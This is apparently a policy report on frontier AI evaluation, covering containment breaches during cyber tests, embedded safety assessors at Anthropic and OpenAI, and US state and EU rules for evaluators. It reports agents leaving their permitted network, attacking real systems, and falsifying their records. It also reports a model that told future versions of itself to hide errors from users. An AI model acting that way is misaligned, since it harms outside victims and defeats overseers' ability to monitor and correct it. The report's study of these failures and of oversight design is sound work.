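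Two of the actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from nine runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Mythos 5 therefore went out of bounds in 21% of its 43 runs and Sol in 3% of its 35, while other models never did in 44 runs. These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models would do this elsewhere. Mythos 5 left accounts and other material online, which later agents found and used, and OpenAI says Sol also reused something left behind by another developer's agent. AISI had separated the runs on its own machines, but they were still connected through the internet.

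Agents did not attack UK AISI's other systems or try to break out of their virtual machines. AISI classifies isolation by tools (what the model can use), host (whether it can access the machine it runs on) and network (what it can connect to). In July the host isolation held, but there was little network isolation. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and concedes that it did not reconsider the decision quickly enough as models improved. All its other evaluations already had fine-grained network controls.

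Flaws in the prompt made the problem worse. It listed the networks that agents could attack and several that they could not, but did not cover what they could do on the internet. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. However, agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the task.

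General security monitoring revealed the incident three days after the evaluation started, when it flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. It could act quickly because it ran the whole environment and did not need anyone's permission.

### The three operators compared

| | OpenAI | Irregular | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended boundary | No open internet, and no contact between agents | No internet access | Internet for downloading tools, attacks only on the simulated networks |
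| Missing boundary | Isolation of the shared service, and a stop after the early alerts | A closed network, checked before the tests, and live monitoring | Limits on what agents could reach, and live monitoring |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face noticed the attack, and OpenAI traced it to its agents | Anthropic found its cases in old records, and Irregular told OpenAI about its case | AISI's security team |
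| Time to public disclosure | 10 days after the attack began, 1 day after OpenAI made the connection | Anthropic: over 3 months after the first case in April, 6 days after finding it. OpenAI: 6 days after hearing from Irregular. Google: over 2 months after the test | About a week after detection |
| What changed | Tighter networks, monitoring of agents' reasoning, new rules for stopping a run | Irregular added safeguards, and Anthropic is extending its monitoring and its checks on contractors | Internet access only with a specific justification, live monitoring, checks that tasks are solvable |

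Irregular and AISI were separate from the developers whose models they tested, but this did not make their environments safer. An outside operator has no commercial reason to hide a model's dangerous abilities, but it can misconfigure a network as easily as a developer can. It may also know less about an unreleased model. OpenAI could have known from its training runs that its agents had been reaching the internet since May, but an outside operator would have known only if OpenAI had noticed and shared this information.

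Separation may have helped more with disclosure. AISI disclosed its own mistakes within about a week, before the outcome of its investigation was clear. But Anthropic and OpenAI also published within days of learning what had happened, and there are too few cases to show that independent bodies are more open. The longest delays were between the breaches and their discovery.

### What tighter containment costs

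Cutting every connection would have prevented most of the harm, but an agent may seem less dangerous than it is if it cannot go online for tools and information as a real attacker would. OpenAI's shared service was already a compromise, since it let agents install software without giving them access to the open internet.

An operator can instead simulate the parts of the internet that the test needs. AISI did this in its September test of GPT-6 Astra, so that attacks on outside targets would hurt nobody. Such a simulation takes work to build and can never be complete. A model may be able to tell from the gaps that it is in a test, which matters most when the evaluator wants to know whether the model will behave well.

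The breaches also revealed the opposite problem, in which a model mistakes the real world for a simulation. Early in one of its runs at Irregular, Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be a real attack if the internet connection was real. It then decided that everything was staged, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct. Harmful software that it had published online ran on 15 real systems. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued anyway. Only the third model, an internal one, stopped because it recognised that its target was real, and by then it had already broken into a company's application. Anthropic was responsible for some of the confusion because its prompt had told all three models that they had no internet access.

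Better instructions would probably help. Anthropic thinks Claude might never have gone online if the prompt had stated which systems were in scope. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to attack its infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and harness from its commercial products. But even a low rate of attacks matters when an operator launches tens of thousands of agents, and evaluators often want to test models without the usual instructions. AISI now says containment should not depend on the model choosing to respect its boundaries.

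### Containment duties for an outside operator

The lessons OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have published suggest what a contract or licence should require of anyone who runs dangerous tests for others.

The network should block every connection by default except those on an approved list. The list has to cover connections between agents and to shared services, as well as to the internet, because OpenAI's agents were supposed to be offline. OpenAI now uses two separate layers of network control for high-risk work, so that a single fault does not let agents out. Before each series of tests, someone who did not set up the network should run a simple program that tries to connect to outside addresses, and the tests should not start if it succeeds. This check could have caught Irregular's error in April, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which exploited a flaw that nobody knew about.

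For that reason the operator also needs to monitor the runs as they happen. OpenAI's new system reads agents' reasoning and actions, and is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. The company says the system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident, so the system may do less well against a new kind of misbehaviour. An outside operator can always watch network traffic, but it can read a closed model's raw reasoning only if the developer provides it. The operator should also store its records where agents cannot change them, because OpenAI's agents put a lot of effort into falsifying theirs.

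Somebody on duty must have the authority to stop a test without proving that something is wrong. On 27 June OpenAI's responders had an alert and a cause but let the run continue. Under the company's new rules, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and OpenAI is working on software that ends a run when nobody answers. When a contractor runs a test, both the contractor and the developer should be able to stop it. Restarting should require approval from someone who is not waiting for the results. OpenAI resumed its evaluations two days after discovering the takeover of its shared service, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

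Reporting rules should require notice to at least the developer, the organisations affected and any other clients who use the same environment. A duty to warn other clients would need an exception to the usual confidentiality clauses. AISI told OpenAI about Sol's actions on 3 August, six days after detecting the incident. OpenAI has promised to review its terms for outside tests, including when testers must notify it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* announces a white paper on running cyber evaluations securely. Victims also need technical details. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events but could not identify the model until the two companies compared the stolen credentials they had found.

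Someone independent should then investigate. Anthropic and AISI both planned reviews by METR as well, which would give METR roughly the same role in incident investigations that Irregular had in cyber tests. If METR's methods are flawed, for example because they rely too much on AI agents to read transcripts, the same error could affect every inquiry it conducts.

Liability is the least settled of these duties. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before it knew the source. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying he saw no malicious intent by OpenAI, and notes that the case is likely to raise questions of liability. A contract could make the operator responsible for the network and the developer responsible for telling the operator what the model has done before. But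 a company that an agent breaks into has signed no such contract and cannot see who made the mistake. The simplest rule would let the victim claim full damages from either the operator or the developer and leave those two to divide the cost.

Such a rule would give both sides a reason to check the network, but it could also drive small evaluators out of this work. OpenAI could pay for a large breach, whereas a nonprofit with a few dozen employees might not survive one. If nobody but the developers could afford the risk, they would go back to running dangerous tests in their own environments. Compulsory insurance would reduce that danger, as would capping what a small evaluator owes and having the developer pay the rest. The developer should not be able to withdraw this protection because it dislikes the evaluator's findings.

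## Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet without permission during training in May 2026, about two months before they attacked Hugging Face. An evaluator that tested only finished models in its own simulation could not have known this, because the evidence was in OpenAI's internal records. After the attack, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside the developer's premises and systems.

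Unlike NASA's checkers, who build their own simulators, embedded assessors work with the developer's models, records and often its computers. They can see much more than an ordinary outside tester, but the developer controls much of what they work with.

### From pledges to agreements

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on all leading AI companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would check whether companies keep their safety commitments, report incidents and assess whether models behave as intended. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise the same day.

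Six days later, Anthropic announced an agreement with the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that embedded evaluators will be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. The agreement is not exclusive. Anthropic promised to bring in other evaluators, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

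Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says the money will build capacity for independent evaluation, while Accenture refers more broadly to AI safety, so the combined $2 billion is not a budget for checking Anthropic's models.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its agreements with the AI evaluators Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, and with Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. It linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that President Trump had presented in late September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge. He praises the choice of assessors but thinks the company is retreating from that pledge.

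Anthropic had meanwhile given METR access, and on 5 November METR published a report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up model development. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report raised concerns about how close the top companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own. So an evaluator with unusual access can still publish a report that leads people to call for regulation of its host.

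### Accenture and the letter on independence

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists the letter's minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, and the evaluators should have no other significant business with those companies and accept no payment or reward that depends on what they find.

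Accenture seems to meet the first condition but probably not the second. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture, built around its Claude models, and plans to train about 30,000 of Accenture's 799,000 staff (about 4%) to use them. This may or may not count as "significant" business, but Accenture clearly has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation.

The third condition is easier to meet. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and a fixed fee does not depend on the findings. Accenture could also afford to lose the contract, which would be much harder for a small evaluator with one large client. A contract worth $200 million a year (an invented figure) would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion.

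But the fee may matter less than Accenture's consulting work. If Accenture reported a serious fault in Claude, the customers it had advised to use Claude might ask for their money back. Anthropic favours neutral funding for evaluations in the long term, but that would not remove this pressure. Accenture would have to separate its evaluators from its sales staff, or Anthropic would have to give the most sensitive assessments to an organisation that sells nothing built on Claude. Anthropic has also been discussing embedded work with nonprofits such as METR, which would fund it themselves.

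### What OpenAI's four assessors examine

The four agreements differ in subject and access. The table combines OpenAI's descriptions, quoted by Mowshowitz and ITPro (*OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), with details from Mother Jones (*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, approved staff |
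| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and separately its monitoring | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training | Approved models, safety documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

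Goodfire's work is the least like an independent check. It is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz says it looks a lot like contract work. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, it is mostly supplementation, which provides a developer with skills it lacks.

The agreement for METR's second assessment was still preliminary in November. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the first would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

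### The terms of the assessments

Each assessment starts with an agreement on its scope. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them. OpenAI and Apollo agreed on four:

- Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion, meaning attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or control.
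- Strong tests do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The second claim has changed since Apollo Research proposed it in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). The developer originally had to claim that strong tests suggest the model has no *propensity* for subversion, but the agreed version covers only the behaviour the tests elicit. This is easier to establish but less reassuring, because a model that recognises the tests could behave well in them and still misbehave elsewhere.

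METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments, but only for the run that OpenAI selected. Choosing the largest run is sensible because it may produce the most capable model, but an assessor confined to that run could miss problems in other models, such as the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

In an earlier pilot, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. These precautions protect OpenAI's secrets, but they may make it hard for an assessor to talk privately with a worried employee.

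The Apollo pilot is larger, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that is about 500 working days in total, compared with 18 on site for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The Apollo researchers can query models at intermediate stages of training and see relevant code, datasets and reinforcement learning runs, including the available reasoning and the rewards the model received. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says their access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, but not merely because it looks bad for the company.

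In many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the assessment team and chooses the employees they may speak to, Mother Jones reports. Apollo can suggest names. A simple calculation shows why an approved list matters. Suppose five of 200 employees know about a certain fault, and the assessors interview some of the 200, chosen at random:

- with 10 interviews, the chance of reaching at least one of the five is about 23%
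- with 50 interviews, it is about 77%

OpenAI could choose a better group than random selection would by picking the people who know most about the subject, or a worse one by picking people who were not involved. Either way, assessors are more likely to hear of an unexpected fault if any of the five can approach them freely.

Apollo's publication rights are the clearest improvement on the summer pilot. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but published only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for removals just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and what it could not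 assess. It calls this right "meta-transparency" and regards it as essential to the pilot.

If the two sides disagree about a redaction, the remedy Apollo describes is to disclose the disagreement publicly. Letting a neutral person read the disputed passage would be a stronger safeguard, because the public cannot tell whether OpenAI removed a real secret or something embarrassing. OpenAI may also sincerely believe that an embarrassing passage should be secret, since the details of a security failure are both sensitive and embarrassing.

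CNA notes that AI companies worry about evaluators taking trade secrets to rivals. A cooling-off period before a former assessor could join a rival would reduce that risk. It should also cover jobs at the company under assessment, because someone who hopes to work at OpenAI next year has a reason to write a mild report. Changes in ownership can also create conflicts. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A sale would have ended Goodfire's independence under the researchers' letter.

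OpenAI generally offers to pay outside assessors. For the pilot, it also supplies Apollo with tools and computing power, and Apollo would have to stop work if OpenAI withdrew them.

### When an employee reports something damaging

A hypothetical case illustrates Apollo's terms. An OpenAI engineer who is not on the approved list writes to an Apollo assessor, reporting that she saw an agent, during internal use, try to weaken a safety test meant for its successor. If she is right, OpenAI's third claim is false.

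The assessor cannot simply meet her and ask for details. According to NPR, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who has not been pre-approved. Apollo can ask for permission to speak to her, but OpenAI can refuse and would probably learn who she is.

Apollo also cannot publish her account just because it believes her. It needs either a formal attestation from OpenAI, a statement confirming the information, or independent evidence. What the public learns then depends on OpenAI's answer and on Apollo's other access:

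| OpenAI's answer | Can Apollo find the evidence itself? | What Apollo can publish |
|---|---|---|
| It attests to the incident | Not needed | The finding, with any redactions |
| It declines | Yes, the logs fall within the agreed scope | The finding, based on the logs, with any redactions |
| It declines | No, the logs concern another model or period | That OpenAI declined an attestation, and how this limits the conclusions |

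In the last case, readers would know that something was missing but not how serious it was. OpenAI might have declined to attest because the engineer had misread the logs, or because she was right. Apollo may know which is more likely but be unable to show why.

The procedure has a legitimate purpose, because an assessor who published rumours could damage a company unfairly, and a formal statement is better evidence than an anonymous remark. But it is weakened by OpenAI's control over both whether the conversation takes place and whether to confirm what was said. One remedy would be to let the engineer speak confidentially to a third organisation, which could inspect the relevant logs without revealing her name.

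### The three dismissed employees

A few weeks before announcing the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees. A spokesperson told CNBC the three had violated the company's policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. OpenAI disputed this account. It said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

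The public evidence does not show who is right. The accounts may be partly compatible, because telling an evaluator about confidential material could be what OpenAI considers a breach of its policy. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would need to know what the employees shared, with whom, and whether they had permission.

The dispute matters for embedded assessment even if OpenAI acted properly, because the engineer in the example would have to weigh her job against the value of her report, knowing that three colleagues had recently been dismissed. A written rule protecting good-faith reports to assessors would help, provided it also covered employees who are not on OpenAI's approved list.

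### Whether the access is "employee-like"

Critics mostly compare the terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She also said that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can give each assessor different terms and has the final say on much of what they investigate.

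Some of the assessors agree that the access falls short. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), a short news item from early December, reports Transluce as saying that its pilot did not offer employee-level access. It also quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated Apollo's assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had previously called the pilot an ambitious first step but acknowledged that the terms did not meet Apollo's own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. If Meinke is right, Apollo may be unable to reach firm conclusions about even the four agreed claims.

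In reply to the earlier criticism, OpenAI said that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to more employees and have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, choosing those most important for the safety claims.

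This is a fair reason to start small, but it doesn't justify calling the result employee-like. That term is vague, since employees at a large company can't see everything either. METR has suggested a more useful standard, under which evaluators would have the same code and infrastructure access as an employee who studies similar questions, including access to training code and the company's simulation tools. An OpenAI safety researcher with a question about a strange training result could presumably ask whoever ran the experiment, while an Apollo assessor may first need OpenAI's approval to do so.

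### What assessors can check only from inside

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. Some of the worst risks, such as a model tampering with the training of its successor, may arise while a company uses the model internally, before release. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. Logs of real work avoid this problem, at least for past behaviour.

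The four claims in the Apollo pilot show where inside access makes the most difference:

| Claim | What a separate simulation can show | What inside access adds |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Little, because it tests the result of training | Training data, rewards and earlier versions of the model |
| Strong tests do not elicit subversion | A good deal, using scenarios the developer has not seen | Earlier versions to compare, and the developer's own results |
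| No attempts during internal use | Only whether an attempt is plausible | Logs of what the model did |
| OpenAI would detect the reasoning | Something, if the evaluator can read the reasoning | The monitoring systems that would have to detect it |

OpenAI has published an example relevant to the first claim. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions telling future versions of itself to hide errors and misbehaviour from users. An evaluator who saw only the released model might find that it tends to conceal mistakes, but would struggle to determine when that tendency appeared or whether the training had rewarded it.

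TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, who says that only training records can establish whether a company trained a model to do well on a shutdown-resistance test. If it did, the score may reflect practice on that kind of test rather than a general willingness to be switched off.

The summer pilot is the best evidence so far that assessors with inside access find things outsiders would miss. In three weeks, two researchers found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. A simulated office or cyber range could not have revealed them, because they were in software that only OpenAI runs. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood have not checked those fixes, but an assessor who stayed longer could.

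### What assessors give up by moving in

The main drawback is that the developer selects much of the evidence. One clear case of subversion in the logs would disprove OpenAI's third claim, but finding none proves little if the subversion involved a model or month that the logs don't cover. Apollo could ask for a full index of internal runs and draw its own random sample, much as METR did with messages in the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI could still withhold secret material from the sample, but Apollo could count and report the gaps.

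The developer's tools create a similar problem. If a search program fails to index some of the logs, both the company's staff and the assessors will miss whatever those logs contain. To apply IEEE's rule for shared tools, assessors could have OpenAI's engineers insert a few harmless records of simulated misbehaviour at places the assessors choose, then check that the search finds them all before relying on it.

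More access also gives the assessors more to read, and six people cannot read the logs of a company that launches tens of thousands of agents, so they will need AI agents to help with the analysis. In the Hugging Face investigation, the three investigators also used AI agents for analysis. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterward that the agents often left out key details or were wrong and overconfident.

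Working on the premises also affects assessors' judgement. Apollo's team comes closest to IEEE's "integrated" form, in which outsiders work beside the developers and may come to share the developers' view of a problem. IEEE calls for rigorous managerial independence even in this form. An assessor lacks that independence if its host approves the team and picks the interviewees.

Embedded assessors can still use their own tests. Apollo could run private scenarios on OpenAI's internal models and compare the results with logs of real use. OpenAI would see the scenarios, since they would run on its machines, so Apollo would have to avoid reusing them or get OpenAI to promise not to train on them. Apollo could also keep a second set outside OpenAI for testing the released model, and compare the results from the two sets for signs that the first had leaked.

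## Laws, standards and proposals for paying evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI admitted embedded assessors by agreement, so each company can decide whether to renew the arrangement and on what terms. A law could limit that discretion. California, Illinois and Connecticut all passed laws on independent checks of AI in 2026, and Congress is considering a bill that would go further. Most of these rules cover who may act as an evaluator, but few cover who chooses the evaluator, and they contain little about test environments.

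### California's designated verifiers and auditor register

California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, creates an official status for evaluators. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies and methods they intend to use, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency has until January 2028 to set up the procedure, although Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that Governor Newsom soon moved some deadlines forward by about a year.

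Developers do not have to hire an IVO, but one that wants an assessment can choose which designated organisation to pay for it. SB 813 allows an IVO to accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but not payment that depends on the result.

The law gives IVOs no right of access to a model and has no rule about who builds or runs the test environment. The closest provision requires the agency, when deciding whether to designate an IVO, to consider whether it has any "operational or management dependence" on the company. Read literally, this could exclude almost everyone who tests closed models, since they need the developer's servers. The agency will probably read it more narrowly. It could, for example, require a contract that stops the developer from cutting off access during a test. The agency must also consider lapses in cybersecurity when it decides whether to suspend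 an IVO, and these might include leaving a test network open to the internet.

Developers might volunteer for an assessment because of its value in court. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed one of the state's published standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an early version of the bill would have given civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model that a designated private body had certified. That immunity would have given developers a strong incentive to get certified but also to look for the most lenient certifier, and both incentives are weaker under the enacted version.

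A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct "covered" audits, which assess the internal controls, processes or systems an AI developer or user needs to comply with state law. Testing what a model can do in a cyber range would probably not count as a covered audit unless a state law required the test.

The register's independence rules are more specific than SB 813's. An auditor may not review its own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit. The second rule covers recent jobs, which Bak-Coleman says the AI Evaluator Forum's standard overlooks. But the legislature weakened the rule on future jobs. The legislative digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that an earlier version barred auditors from working for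 the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version only forbids them to seek or accept such a job while taking part in the audit.

### Illinois's compulsory audit

Illinois's SB 315 is the first American state law to require independent audits of the leading AI developers. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that are responsible for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that these companies must retain an auditor every year from January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

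The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, reports that the only financial interest allowed between them is the fee, which cannot depend on the result. Read strictly, this could rule out a consulting company that sells services built on the developer's model, as Accenture does with Claude. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the rule as a ban on either party having a financial interest in the other, which would clearly cover shares but perhaps not a joint sales business.

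Illinois is much stronger on access. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published material. Evaluators who work by agreement have no such legal entitlement. The developer and auditor could still disagree about what is "reasonably necessary", and a developer that has hired the auditor is well placed to get its way.

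However, an auditor can do this job without running a model. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring "an independent audit of compliance" with its section on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. Crowell describes the audits more broadly, as examining risks and mitigations, but the quoted wording supports the narrower reading. Under that reading, simulated tests are relevant only indirectly. The framework has to cover the use of third-party evaluators, so the auditor can check whether the company did the outside testing it promised, but a company that had promised very little could pass.

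The publication rule partly solves the problem of hidden results. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It therefore cannot keep an unfavourable report entirely secret, as it could with some of the confidential assessments that Brundage and colleagues describe.

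### Connecticut, Congress and the European code

Connecticut is trying a voluntary pilot under a law passed in May 2026. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* reports that the state can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against the state's own risk standards. A company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Because the evaluator does not set the standard, Connecticut has more control than California over what a pass means.

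The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would be the strictest of the American measures. Large developers would have to be assessed every six months by an IVO licensed through the Department of Commerce, to verify that they are mitigating catastrophic risks. CAISI, the government centre that already tests models for dangerous abilities, would also develop evaluation frameworks and standards. Its experience makes it a sensible choice, but it would be setting standards for work it also does itself.

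A separate federal draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would make CAISI the main licensing body and protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. It would also override some state AI laws, so parts of the California and Illinois systems might end before they are tested.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Under the version published in July 2025, signatories whose models pose systemic risks agree to have qualified independent evaluators test those models, in addition to doing their own tests. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is realistic, but it favours developers that set their requirements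 for evaluators so high that nobody meets them.

The developer appoints the evaluator, but the code calls for giving the evaluator adequate access and time, with 20 business days as a guide. Adequate access can include the model's internal activations and a version with the fewest safeguards. These terms are more useful for running simulations than the right to read documents under Illinois law, although "adequate" leaves much to negotiation.

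| Measure | Who must undergo a check | Who selects the evaluator | What the evaluator checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nobody | The client, from IVOs designated by the state | Risks of an AI system or model |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | The client, from registered auditors | Controls needed to comply with state law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, every year from 2028 | The developer | Compliance and internal controls |
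| Connecticut pilot | Nobody | The state approves up to five IVOs | AI systems, against state standards |
| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | Large developers, every six months | The Commerce Department licenses the IVOs | Whether the developer mitigates catastrophic risks |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risks, with exceptions | The developer | Model behaviour and abilities related to those risks |

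In IEEE's terms, the California and Illinois laws mostly address financial independence, and they only partly secure it. They forbid payment that depends on the result, but the developer still controls the money. SB 813 also partly protects managerial independence by requiring the agency to consider whether an IVO reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. In both states, however, the developer chooses the auditor. The laws leave technical independence largely up to the evaluator. None of the provisions described here requires a developer to let an outsider run its model in an environment the developer does not control.

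### AEF-1 and the four assurance levels

Evaluators have tried to fill these gaps by writing standards. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers independence, access and transparency, and its guideline on evaluation time matches the one in the EU code. An evaluator can cite AEF-1 to refuse a job with a four-day deadline, and readers can ask whether a published test met its conditions. But the standard binds only evaluators who adopt it, so a developer can hire one who hasn't.

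Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence a reader should place in an audit.

| Level | Typical length | What it adds | What it can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Private tests of one system, with several model versions and removable filters | Skills that need sophisticated elicitation, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
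| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Repeats of some company tests, interviews across departments, a check that the tested model is the one customers use | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
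| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several separate audit teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost estimates are loose. They recommend AAL-1 for all leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026, but considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 impossible at the time.

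Moving up the levels mainly reduces what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the thing examined but wrong about the company. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a company's flagship product is well controlled but never examine an internal research model with wider permissions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on such a model, which even a flawless AAL-1 audit of GPT-5.6 Sol could have missed.

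Apollo's pilot at OpenAI shows how hard assigning a level can be in practice. Like AAL-2, the pilot lasts for months and includes training data and staff interviews. But AAL-2 also covers company practices more broadly, while Apollo says OpenAI confined the pilot to one part of one model's training. A single label would hide this difference unless the report also stated the scope.

The higher levels also have stricter independence requirements. AAL-1 requires ordinary disclosure of conflicts, and AAL-2 adds cooling-off periods and a limit on how much an auditor relies on one client. Only AAL-3 requires the auditor's payment to come from someone other than the audited company. This order is practical because a payment system takes years to build, but it reserves the strongest financial protection for audits that hardly anyone can perform yet. For some time, the public will mostly see results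 from AAL-1 audits, in which the auditor relies most on what the company says.

Brundage and colleagues are also more specific about the test environment than the laws are. They point out that regulators operate their own test facilities for food, medical devices and car emissions. For AI, an evaluator could use a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that would hide the developer's weights from the evaluator and the evaluator's scenarios from the developer. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. If the method worked for large models, a law could reasonably require it.

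### Four sources of money

When developers pay for their own evaluations, they cover a cost that their products create. The economic justification is that companies know more than outsiders about the risks of their products and may spend too little on investigating them. Funding also grows with the number of models. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and Illinois's audits will work the same way. The drawback is that an evaluator who wants more work has to please the developer.

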